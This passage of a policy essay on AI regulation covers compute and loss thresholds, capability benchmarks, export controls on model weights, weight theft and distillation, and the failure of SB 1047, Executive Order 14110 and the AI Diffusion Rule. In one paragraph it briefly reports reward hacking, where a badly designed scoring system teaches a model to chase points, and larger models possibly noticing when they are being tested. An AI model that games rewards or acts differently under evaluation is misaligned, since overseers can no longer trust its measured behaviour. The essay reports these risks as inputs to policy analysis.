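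But someone generally has to train the stronger model first, which suggests that compute still helps to predict who reaches an ability first, even if it can't predict who has that ability a year later. Besides using distillation, developers that are behind can catch up by adopting methods that the leaders have already proved, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out.

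Developers can also reuse their own models, either by starting a new training run from old weights or by adding layers to a finished model and continuing to train it. The new model keeps what the old one learned, so training it takes less compute than starting from scratch.

### Adjusting the count

Pistillo and Villalobos propose correcting the compute figure for each of these techniques except reinforcement learning, which they treat as a form of fine-tuning. The examples in the table apply their corrections to a threshold of 10^26.

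| Technique | Proposed correction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count it if it exceeds 15% of the original training compute | 9 × 10^25 plus 1.8 × 10^25 of fine-tuning makes 1.08 × 10^26 |
| Distillation and other reuse | Allow for a saving of up to about tenfold | A run of 2 × 10^25 counts as up to 2 × 10^26 |
| Expansion of an existing model | Allow for a saving of 20% to 76% | A run of 5 × 10^25 counts as between 6.3 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^26 |
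| Extra compute during use | Treat 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount as saving about 100-fold in training | A model trained with 10^24 operations counts as about 10^26 |

The 15% figure comes from evidence that fine-tuning improves a language model's general performance by about 2% once the compute used for fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos think extra compute during use can replace even more training in mathematics and programming. Using 100,000 to a million times more compute at that stage might reduce the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

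The corrections would catch models that a simple count misses, but they lose much of what makes compute attractive to regulators. The expanded model in the table could fall on either side of the threshold, depending on which saving an official assumes. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure these savings. The last correction is the hardest to apply, because a developer can't know before release how much compute its customers will use on a question.

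### Pretraining loss as a limit

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based on a different measure, pretraining loss, along with other measurements. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggested that developers agree on these limits and not cross one until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

For a text of T tokens, the loss is:

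L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p

Here p is the probability the model gave each token that actually came next. OpenAI's figures are 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

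Loss has an advantage over compute because it reflects improvements in pretraining methods. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a count of operations would reflect only the investment.

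Pachocki concedes that loss doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining, which is why o3 and GPT-4o look almost the same in Kaplan's comparison. Loss figures from different companies are also hard to compare. OpenAI tests its models on its own private code, and companies split text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token. If a limit on loss applied, a developer could train on less of the kind of text used in the test to report a worse loss without making the model much less capable elsewhere.

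Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would give developers a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed scoring system can teach a model to chase points or pursue the wrong goals. In Anthropic's automated tests, its models with more pretraining had lower misalignment scores, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that the larger models may also be better at noticing when they are being tested. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic also pointed out that developers could spend a pause looking for better training methods and then advance faster when it ended.

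### Benchmarks, size and direct tests

A benchmark index measures the finished model, so it does rank o3 above GPT-4.5. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method, which comes from the work of Ho and colleagues, places models and benchmarks on a common scale. In simplified form:

expected score = σ(a × (ability − difficulty))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *a* describes how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model can be scored without taking every test, because other models' results show how hard each test is. Epoch's own scores, 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3, are close to Kaplan's.

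Measured capability still depends on the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures but not on a fourth, which was based on a test called WeirdML V2. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning may not have targeted those conditions. Developers can also raise a model's score by training it for the tests in an index, while a legal limit based on these scores would give them an incentive to make the model score badly.

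The number of weights is easy to check, but developers can easily keep it just below a limit such as China's, and it is a poor measure of ability. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, using about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla learned from more than four times as much text and performed better.

Direct tests of whether a model can, for example, break into a network or help someone make a weapon come closest to measuring what a law is meant to control. Gupta and Reddie favour regularly updated tests of this kind, which would also cover small specialised systems that a general index leaves out. But the results can be very imprecise. METR measures the length of the programming tasks that a model can complete, judged by how long they take a person. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports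 that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the test could no longer show the limit of its ability. If the law had set a limit of 24 hours, which falls within that range, the test could not have settled whether the model was allowed.

Kaplan suggests combining capability indices, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, data on how much AI speeds up research, independent auditors inside the companies, and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor. Most of these require a finished model. Training compute is still one of the few measures a regulator can apply before a run begins.

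### Measuring how often a threshold misses

Researchers could test a threshold directly if developers disclosed the total training compute of each model. They would choose a capability score that matters for policy and count how many models above that score fall below the compute threshold. The table shows the calculation for 40 invented models, ten of which exceed the chosen score.

| Compute threshold | Capable models caught | Capable models missed | Less capable models caught |
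|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 3 | 7 (70%) | 1 |
| 3 × 10^25 | 6 | 4 (40%) | 5 |
| 10^25 | 8 | 2 (20%) | 14 |

A lower threshold misses fewer capable models but covers more models that officials have little reason to examine. The extra coverage matters less for a reporting requirement than for a ban.

A fair comparison of training compute and capability would require every company to count the compute used for reinforcement learning, generated data and reused models in the same way. Independent testers would have to score the models, including those that developers have not released. The comparison would need repeating at least once a year, because efficiency gains would soon make the first result out of date.

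Both halves of this data are incomplete. Ansari finds that the EU threshold and the former American reporting rule both relied on developers to report their own compute, with no independent technical check. Cloud companies' billing records could now provide a check for rented machines, but not for developers that own their data centres. Chips with secure built-in counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to come into wide use.

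Anthropic could answer part of the question sooner by publishing the total training compute for each Claude model. If only Mythos and Fable exceed 10^26 operations and the models below that threshold are clearly weaker, the threshold still identifies the company's most capable models. If an Opus model below the threshold performs about as well as Mythos and Fable, the threshold fails even within a single company, where training methods should differ least.

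## Can weights be kept from foreign rivals?

An export licence for model weights protects a country's lead only if the weights stay where the licence allows and rivals cannot get equally good ones elsewhere. Supporters of licensing think both conditions hold for long enough to make it useful. Critics expect copies to leak, foreign developers to train their own models on the licensed models' answers, and a Chinese company to publish equally good weights within months.

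### How far the best open models trail

The usual way to measure the gap between open and closed models is to find the first closed model that did as well as the best open one, and count the days since the closed model's release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with a general index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

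The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department, found a larger gap in May, when it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, a model eight months older. In July, CAISI (2026) rated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2 overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking.

Researchers have measured the lag of open-weight models most often in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, reports Epoch AI's result for the newer GLM-5.3. The table also includes Epoch AI's general index and a calculation by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open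 models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes Mozilla's calculation.

| Date (2026) | Evaluator | Field | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI | Five fields combined | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| May | Epoch AI | General index | Average since January | 4 months |
| July | CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| July | CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
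| July | AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| September | Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | Trend across models | 4.4 months |
| October | Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| December | Raschka | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its report, V4 Pro looked only two months behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or because its questions end up in their training data, so the private results are probably more reliable.

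The size of the gap also depends on the skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares that model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5% on a set of school competition mathematics problems. The scores were 41.7% and 80.1% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, and 21.4% and 57.2% on a test of turning known flaws in Chrome into working attacks. An average over these tests understates the gap in the abilities that matter most for an export rule.

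All these figures are counted from a closed model's public release. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A thief or foreign partner who obtained unreleased weights would gain more than one would estimate from these figures.

### What three to eight months are worth

Supporters of licensing value a gap of a few months because defenders can use the time. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which people with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers have equivalent tools. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisations that received it found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. That August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which can also build complete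 attacks on its own.

But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases at roughly $1,000 each. A four-month lead helps a company that updates its software in a week much more than it helps a hospital that takes a year.

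Some supporters think a short lead could become permanent. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* argues that if AI systems begin improving themselves, the country with the most computing power at that moment may never lose its advantage. But the article proposes protecting that advantage by controlling chips. It quotes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's head, as telling investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000.

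Opponents draw the opposite conclusion from the same months. They argue that requiring a licence for any one model holds rivals back only until an equal open model appears, while the exporter may lose foreign customers for good. Uren (2026) took this view in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He was too early for the models available then, since GLM-5.2 scored well under half as high as Mythos Preview on the Chrome test. By September, Anthropic itself was saying that models with similar abilities had arrived.

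Customers who cannot rely on American models have alternatives. Singapore's national language model, SEA-LION, now builds on Alibaba's Qwen, the National Law Review notes. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, use of American models rose by two-thirds between May and June 2026 while use of Chinese ones tripled, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. The article gives Washington's unpredictable access rules as one cause. However, the Fable 5 shutdown and the release of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 both happened in June, and Chinese models are much cheaper, so the figures can't show how much the shutdown contributed.

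Fewer foreign weights could match American ones if more Chinese developers withhold their weights or cut their models' hacking abilities, as Ding and Anderson found some had done after the draft export rules appeared. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that tighter rules on renting chips, together with better defences against copying, could widen the gap between American and Chinese models to nine months. An American licence would then protect more than it does now, largely because of other policies.

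### Why a file is harder to hold than a chip

Chips are physical objects with serial numbers. A smuggler has to buy each one, move it across a border and install it in a building with a large power supply, and if a chip is stolen, its owner can see that it is missing. Model weights are stored in files, and copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. The thief also has to succeed only once, because he can then make as many more copies as he likes.

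Size offers some protection, but less each year as networks improve. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Tom's Hardware gives the size of its files as about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one consumer hard drive. A connection of one gigabit per second, common in offices, could carry it in about three and a half hours:

1.56 × 10^12 bytes × 8 ÷ 10^9 bits per second ≈ 12,500 seconds

Stolen weights are harder to use than to copy. Mozilla recommends 64 or more AI chips for running Kimi K3. A criminal group would struggle to assemble that many, though it could rent them, and a government could certainly supply them. Chip controls therefore limit what a thief can do with stolen weights, especially how many copies he can run.

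Developers also can't lock the weights away, because they have to be on every machine that answers customers' questions, and engineers need access to train and repair the model. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published the best-known assessment of the problem in 2024. They identified 38 kinds of attack on weights, including hacking, bribery and physical break-ins, and defined five levels of security by the attackers each could stop. They concluded that no company could yet reach the highest level, which would withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states, and that reaching it would require government help. Anthropic's security standard of May 2025 likewise excluded state programmes that specifically target the company.

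The confirmed leaks of weights had simpler causes, and both happened after the developer had voluntarily shared the weights. Meta gave approved researchers its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of Mistral's models.

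Insiders have taken other valuable material. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres for the benefit of China. None of these cases involved a foreign government obtaining the weights of a leading closed model. That is only mildly reassuring, because a spy agency would keep such a theft secret and American state laws don't require a developer to report a theft if nobody is injured.

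### What a licence can do about theft

An export control on model weights mainly affects people who would otherwise have sent them abroad lawfully. It does little to stop thieves, who would not apply for a licence. It can punish them afterwards, but theft was already a crime, and the law is hard to enforce against an intelligence officer in another country.

Licensing still helps with leaks such as Meta's and Mistral's, because it reduces the number of recipients and lets officials attach conditions, such as the AI Diffusion Rule's storage standards. Governments can also include conditions on weights in licences for other things, such as chips. The National Law Review describes a January 2026 rule on exporting chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 to China. Among other conditions, the rule requires cloud companies receiving the chips to promise not to transfer model weights trained on them.

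These conditions don't protect the developer's own network, which is the most likely target. A government more worried about espionage than about careless customers would do better to set security standards for domestic developers, as the EU already does in general terms.

### Learning from a model's answers

A rival without the weights can also train its own model on the original model's outputs, which is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In July the US Treasury Secretary and the president's science adviser called such distillation stealing, according to Transformer.

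How much the Chinese companies gained is less certain. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would contain 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. That is far too little to replace pre-training, but plenty to teach a model that already has broad knowledge how to reason or write software. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *On Kimi K3* that distillation from Claude explains part of that model's strength but nowhere near all of it, since Kimi K3 was also the largest open model so far. Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Both Anthropic, which made the accusation, and the laboratories have a commercial interest in being believed.

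A control on weights does not stop this copying, and may encourage it by steering foreign users towards the API. The AI Diffusion Rule's special count for synthetic data would not have helped much, because a company could have distilled an American model and published the resulting weights freely.

Stopping distillation requires other tools. Developers can check who their customers are, look for suspicious patterns of questions and hide the model's reasoning. Anthropic said in October that it had strengthened its defences. The government could put offending companies on a trade blacklist. Restricting API access by nationality, as the Commerce Department did in June, would cut off millions of honest users, and a determined company could still get access through false accounts.

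### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried to control the export of powerful software before. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption as a munition. Encryption scrambles messages so that only the holder of a key can read them, and companies could easily export mass-market encryption programs only if the keys were 40 bits or shorter. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for the National Security Agency to try them all.

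Faster computers soon made this limit too low to keep customers safe. In January 1997 a graduate student used a network of university computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. By then the government had begun to allow 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many possible values, for companies that promised to build in a way for officials to recover the keys. In July 1998 a machine built by a campaign group broke a 56-bit key in under three days.

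While the United States restricted encryption exports, foreign companies sold stronger products. A 1999 survey led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. President Clinton's executive order of November 1996 had already held that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed. That position lasted until January 2000, when the Commerce Department let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. Lost sales, pressure from Congress and court rulings on code as speech contributed to the change, but foreign competition made it hard to argue that the controls still kept strong encryption from anyone.

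Critics of controls on weights expect the same outcome, and on foreign availability the comparison is a good one. It is weaker in other respects:

- A small team could write a strong encryption program from published mathematics. Matching a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, which the United States also controls.
- Encryption has to run on the customer's machine. A developer can earn money from a model abroad without shipping it, so a control on weights costs exporters less.
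- A good encryption method stays useful for decades, so one foreign equal was enough to defeat the control permanently. Each new generation of models opens a new gap.
- Encryption mostly protects the people who use it. A model that can break into computers gives attackers something as well.

### What would settle the disagreement

The most useful evidence would be a regular record of how long open models take to match each new closed model, kept separately for each dangerous ability. Epoch AI already publishes dated figures for hacking, spatial reasoning and general ability. Evaluators should choose the tests in advance and keep them private, as CAISI does with some of its own. They should also record when the developer finished the closed model, because its weights are worth stealing from that day on.

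The existing data are weakest on biology. CAISI tested how readily GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biological questions, but not whether the answers were correct, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities. If open models trail by two months in hacking but two years in biology, a licence might be pointless for hacking but still worthwhile for biological dangers.

The record would have to be compared with the time defenders need. If operators of hospitals and power grids take six months to install most of their urgent repairs, a three-month lead would leave many of them exposed, while a nine-month lead would give them time for most of the work. Developers could confidentially report every confirmed theft of weights to a government office, including thefts that have harmed nobody. To measure the effect of distillation, a laboratory could train two copies of a model, one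 with another company's outputs and one without, and publish the difference.

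## Why the limits failed: technical, political and legal explanations

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the Commerce Department declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and Congress let several licensing bills lapse. No court struck down any of the American measures that would have limited large models or licensed their weights. Some people blame the choice of compute as the measure, while others blame lobbying, the change of president, angry allies or weak legal authority. These explanations can all be partly true, but each fits some measures much better than others.

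### Newsom's objections and the bill he signed a year later

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave mainly technical reasons. He warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a system. A large model doing simple tasks would have faced the same strict standards as one that made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

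Legislators could widen a law to cover small models or narrow it to exclude harmless uses, so worries about either are not an obvious reason to have no law. Newsom himself wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, also objected to regulating use instead, arguing that rules about what people may do with an unsafe system are very hard to enforce once a developer has built it.

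Both of Newsom's objections to SB 1047 also apply to SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added no lower one for specialised models, so neither bill would have covered Evo 2, a genome model that took about a forty-fifth of that amount. Like SB 1047, SB 53 also takes no account of what a model is used for.

SB 53 mainly changed what the threshold triggers. It dropped the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, the shutdown requirement, the audits and the customer checks by cloud companies. Governor Hochul made a similar change to New York's RAISE Act, accepting the same number but having the ban on dangerous deployments removed. If the number had been the main problem, both governors would probably have changed it.

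A weaker version of the technical explanation fits better. Heim and Koessler argued that a crude measure can justify a light duty but not a heavy one, and Newsom may have reasoned the same way. His veto message asked for rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. In June 2025, an expert group he convened after the veto found training compute the most attractive of the cost-based thresholds but advised legislators to combine it with other measures. SB 53 does this by adding a revenue test for its stricter duties.

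Companies also disliked the heavy duties for commercial reasons, so Newsom would have found a bill without them easier to sign, whatever he thought of compute thresholds. Hooker published her criticism of compute thresholds before the veto, but Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models fell below 10^26 operations only after all these measures had failed, so the disclosure can't explain any of the failures.

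### The campaign over SB 1047

The California State Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). That was five votes short of the 54 the Assembly would have needed to override a veto, and California's legislature had not overridden a governor since 1979.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, represents San Francisco, where many AI companies have offices. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would have had to submit their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm from models they directly controlled.

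OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, criticised the bill because it might harm innovation, and eight other California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto it.

The bill's supporters included Elon Musk, who owned an AI company, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting many of them, said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The industry was divided, although most of the money was on the opposing side.

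Newsom's public remarks suggest that these economic arguments influenced him. At a conference in San Francisco 12 days before the veto, he worried about the bill's "chilling effect", particularly on open-source developers. He did not mention open source in his veto message, but he noted in its opening paragraphs that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. This is evidence that he cared about the industry's future in the state, but not that lobbyists changed his mind, since a governor of California would have his own reasons to care.

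Newsom did reject some of the opponents' claims. He wrote that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve or no role for California, and that a state law "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. Courthouse News reported that Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who thinks AI developers need oversight. But Wiener later wrote SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed before Newsom signed it and which other large developers resisted much less. The lobbying explanation fits this sequence well.

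### The revocation of Executive Order 14110

The federal reporting rules ended with the change of administration. In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's order, arguing that it held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. Trump revoked it on his first day in office, along with 77 other Biden-era orders and memoranda. Three days later he ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under it and to suspend or withdraw whatever conflicted with the new policy. That left little basis for the quarterly reports BIS had proposed in September 2024.

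The White House said that the order had placed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association later quoted this phrase to the administration in its comments on the AI Diffusion Rule (SIA, 2025). The burden is a weak reason for ending the compute threshold. BIS expected its draft rule to take 5,000 hours a year, which, spread over 15 companies, is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one employee. But the order also dealt with civil rights, workers, immigration and much else, and the White House objected to it as a whole and does not seem to have considered the threshold separately.

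Trump promised to revoke the order months before DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, so DeepSeek can't have caused the change in policy, although it is sometimes given as a cause. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked the order. American share prices fell a week later, when Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day.

R1 could have influenced what happened next. DeepSeek built it on a model with 37 billion active weights, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

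6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek trained a strong Chinese model with about a thirtieth of the compute specified in the American threshold, and published the weights. Neither the reporting rules nor the export control on weights would have covered the model, even if an American company had made it. In its comment to BIS, the Cato Institute cited the "DeepSeek moment" as evidence that American leadership was not assured, and argued that American companies needed to spread their models around the world.

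Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent that April, drew the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry, calling the rule essential to competing with China and asking the government to strengthen it. Fear of falling behind China motivated both the rule and the campaign against it, so that fear alone doesn't explain why the rule's opponents won.

### What companies and allies disliked about the AI Diffusion Rule

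Opposition to the export rule began before BIS issued it. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle lobbied against the plan, and Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Blasts Biden AI Move, Lauds Trump Actions* (2025) reported that trade associations for chip makers and their suppliers wrote to Biden to complain. On the day the White House announced the rule, according to Fortune, Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called it "sweeping overreach" and a "regulatory morass" that officials had drafted in secret. Nvidia made more money selling chips abroad than in the United States.

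Opposition to the rule continued under Trump. On 20 March the technology trade group TechNet asked the Commerce Secretary to review it (*Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association filed its comments a month early, because companies would have to start complying on 15 May, the day the comment period closed. Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit Burdensome AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) also lists Google, OpenAI, Republican senators and European Union officials among the critics. Jeffrey Kessler, who later became head of BIS, told the Senate in February that he had reservations about the rule.

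Governments objected mainly to where the rule ranked them. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 listed close allies. The other 17, including Poland, were in the middle tier with Israel, Mexico, Switzerland and more than 100 others, and faced quotas on chips. A European Commission spokesman said that EU countries were an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that, through the rule, the United States had told 120 nations they could not necessarily count on American AI. Chip makers warned that these countries might buy from China instead.

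Nearly all of these complaints concern chips. The control on weights would have cost companies much less at first. When BIS issued the rule, no publicly known model had passed 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3, which xAI released that February, took several times as many. But few developers had a model that large, so few could point to a sale that the control would prevent. Developers could also keep serving foreign customers through an API, publish their weights, or store them in their own secure data centres in most countries. The chip quotas, by contrast, would have affected orders that customers were already placing.

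Some comments went beyond chips. The Cato Institute objected to limits on spreading models because developers learn from how people around the world use them. IAPS's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* treats access to the most advanced models as a strategic advantage in itself, which is an argument for guarding them. *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises the technical problems of algorithmic progress and of export rules that concentrate on pre-training. It is dated 14 May, a day after Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule.

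### The reasons Commerce gave

In its announcement of 13 May 2025, Commerce said that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries. None of these objections was specific to model weights. Trump was visiting the Middle East that week, and his stops included countries whose chip purchases the rule would have limited. Commerce promised a replacement, but Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) noted that the department's actions on 13 May did not address some parts of the old rule.

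The replacement took much longer than expected. On 13 March 2026 BIS withdrew the draft it had sent to the White House budget office in February, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS gave no public explanation.

In May 2026, Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), answered Senator Warren's question about whether the press release counted as a rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) finds that Commerce did not have to send Congress its plan to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule, because the plan was not yet final. But the policy of not enforcing the rule was final and changed companies' obligations, so Commerce should have submitted it to Congress first. Congress could then have rejected it by a fast-track vote. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public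 how it would use its discretion.

GAO's decision did not restore the licence requirement. It does show that Commerce chose to end the rule and did so without following the full legal procedure, which counts against the idea that the law compelled it to.

The November 2026 rule removed the control on weights. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the rule's text as saying that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security does not mention weights.

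The November rule also requires exporters to check who the customers of foreign data centres are, which would be unlikely if the administration had mainly wanted to spare companies paperwork. WilmerHale notes that the new threshold for computing power is less than half what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export without a licence. The diplomatic explanation fits better. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS abolished the country tiers and cut the worldwide licence requirement for chips back to a shorter list of destinations. Morrison Foerster also traces the reversal of May 2025 to protests from industry and American partners and allies.

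None of this explains why BIS dropped the control on weights instead of moving it into the new rule, as it did with some of the chip provisions. The administration was willing to restrict models, since it had used export law against two of Anthropic's in June. It may have preferred letters about named models to a general threshold, or seen no point in keeping an unused category. WilmerHale interprets the credit given to the Treasury and the National Security Council as a sign that agencies disagreed about the rule. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027, so companies and researchers can still ask BIS to restore the control.

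### How far existing law went

Biden based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Presidents mostly use it to put government orders ahead of private ones and to expand the supply of scarce goods, but section 705 also lets them demand information from companies. BIS had long used that section to survey industries that matter to defence, and it treated AI as another such industry.

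Critics argued that Congress had passed the act to deal with shortages and emergencies, and that regular reports on a company's plans to develop a commercial product went well beyond a survey. Defenders could point to the section's broad wording and to the military uses of AI. The courts never resolved the question, and no company had successfully challenged the order when Trump revoked it, less than a year after BIS sent out its first survey.

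Even on the broadest reading, section 705 only allows the government to collect information, not to forbid a training run or the publication of weights. A federal agency that wanted to license models inside the United States would have needed a new law, like the one that lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission license reactors. The Supreme Court had made it harder for agencies to rely on broad readings of existing laws. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required clear permission from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance, and in *Loper Bright* (2024) it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

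This explains why Biden's order stopped at reporting, but not why Congress never passed a licensing law, which it could have done. It also doesn't apply to SB 1047, because states can regulate companies without permission from Congress unless a federal law prevents it.

The legal basis of the federal measures affected how easily they could be ended. A new president can revoke an executive order with a signature, and a press release was enough to stop enforcement of an export rule.

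Commerce's export regulations also generally exclude published technology and software, but the department has narrowed this exclusion before. Some published encryption software remains subject to export rules, and in 2020 Commerce extended its control to files posted online that let a 3D printer or machine tool make a gun. BIS could have tried something similar for open weights, but it left them out of the AI Diffusion Rule on policy grounds, saying that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks.

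### Code as speech

A ban on publishing weights would also have had to comply with the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. The main precedents come from the encryption disputes of the 1990s.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wrote an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley and wanted to publish its source code. The government told him he needed an export licence. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The judges objected especially to how much discretion the rules gave officials, who had no firm deadline and whose refusals courts could not review.

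Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. In April 2000, another appeals court agreed in his case that source code is protected speech. But it added that code also makes computers do things, and that the government may regulate this function if the public interest is important enough and the rule restricts no more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that test.

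These rulings give opponents of a licence for publishing weights a real argument, but a limited one:

- The court in Bernstein's case withdrew its opinion to hear the case again, and the government relaxed its rules before it did. The opinion therefore isn't binding.
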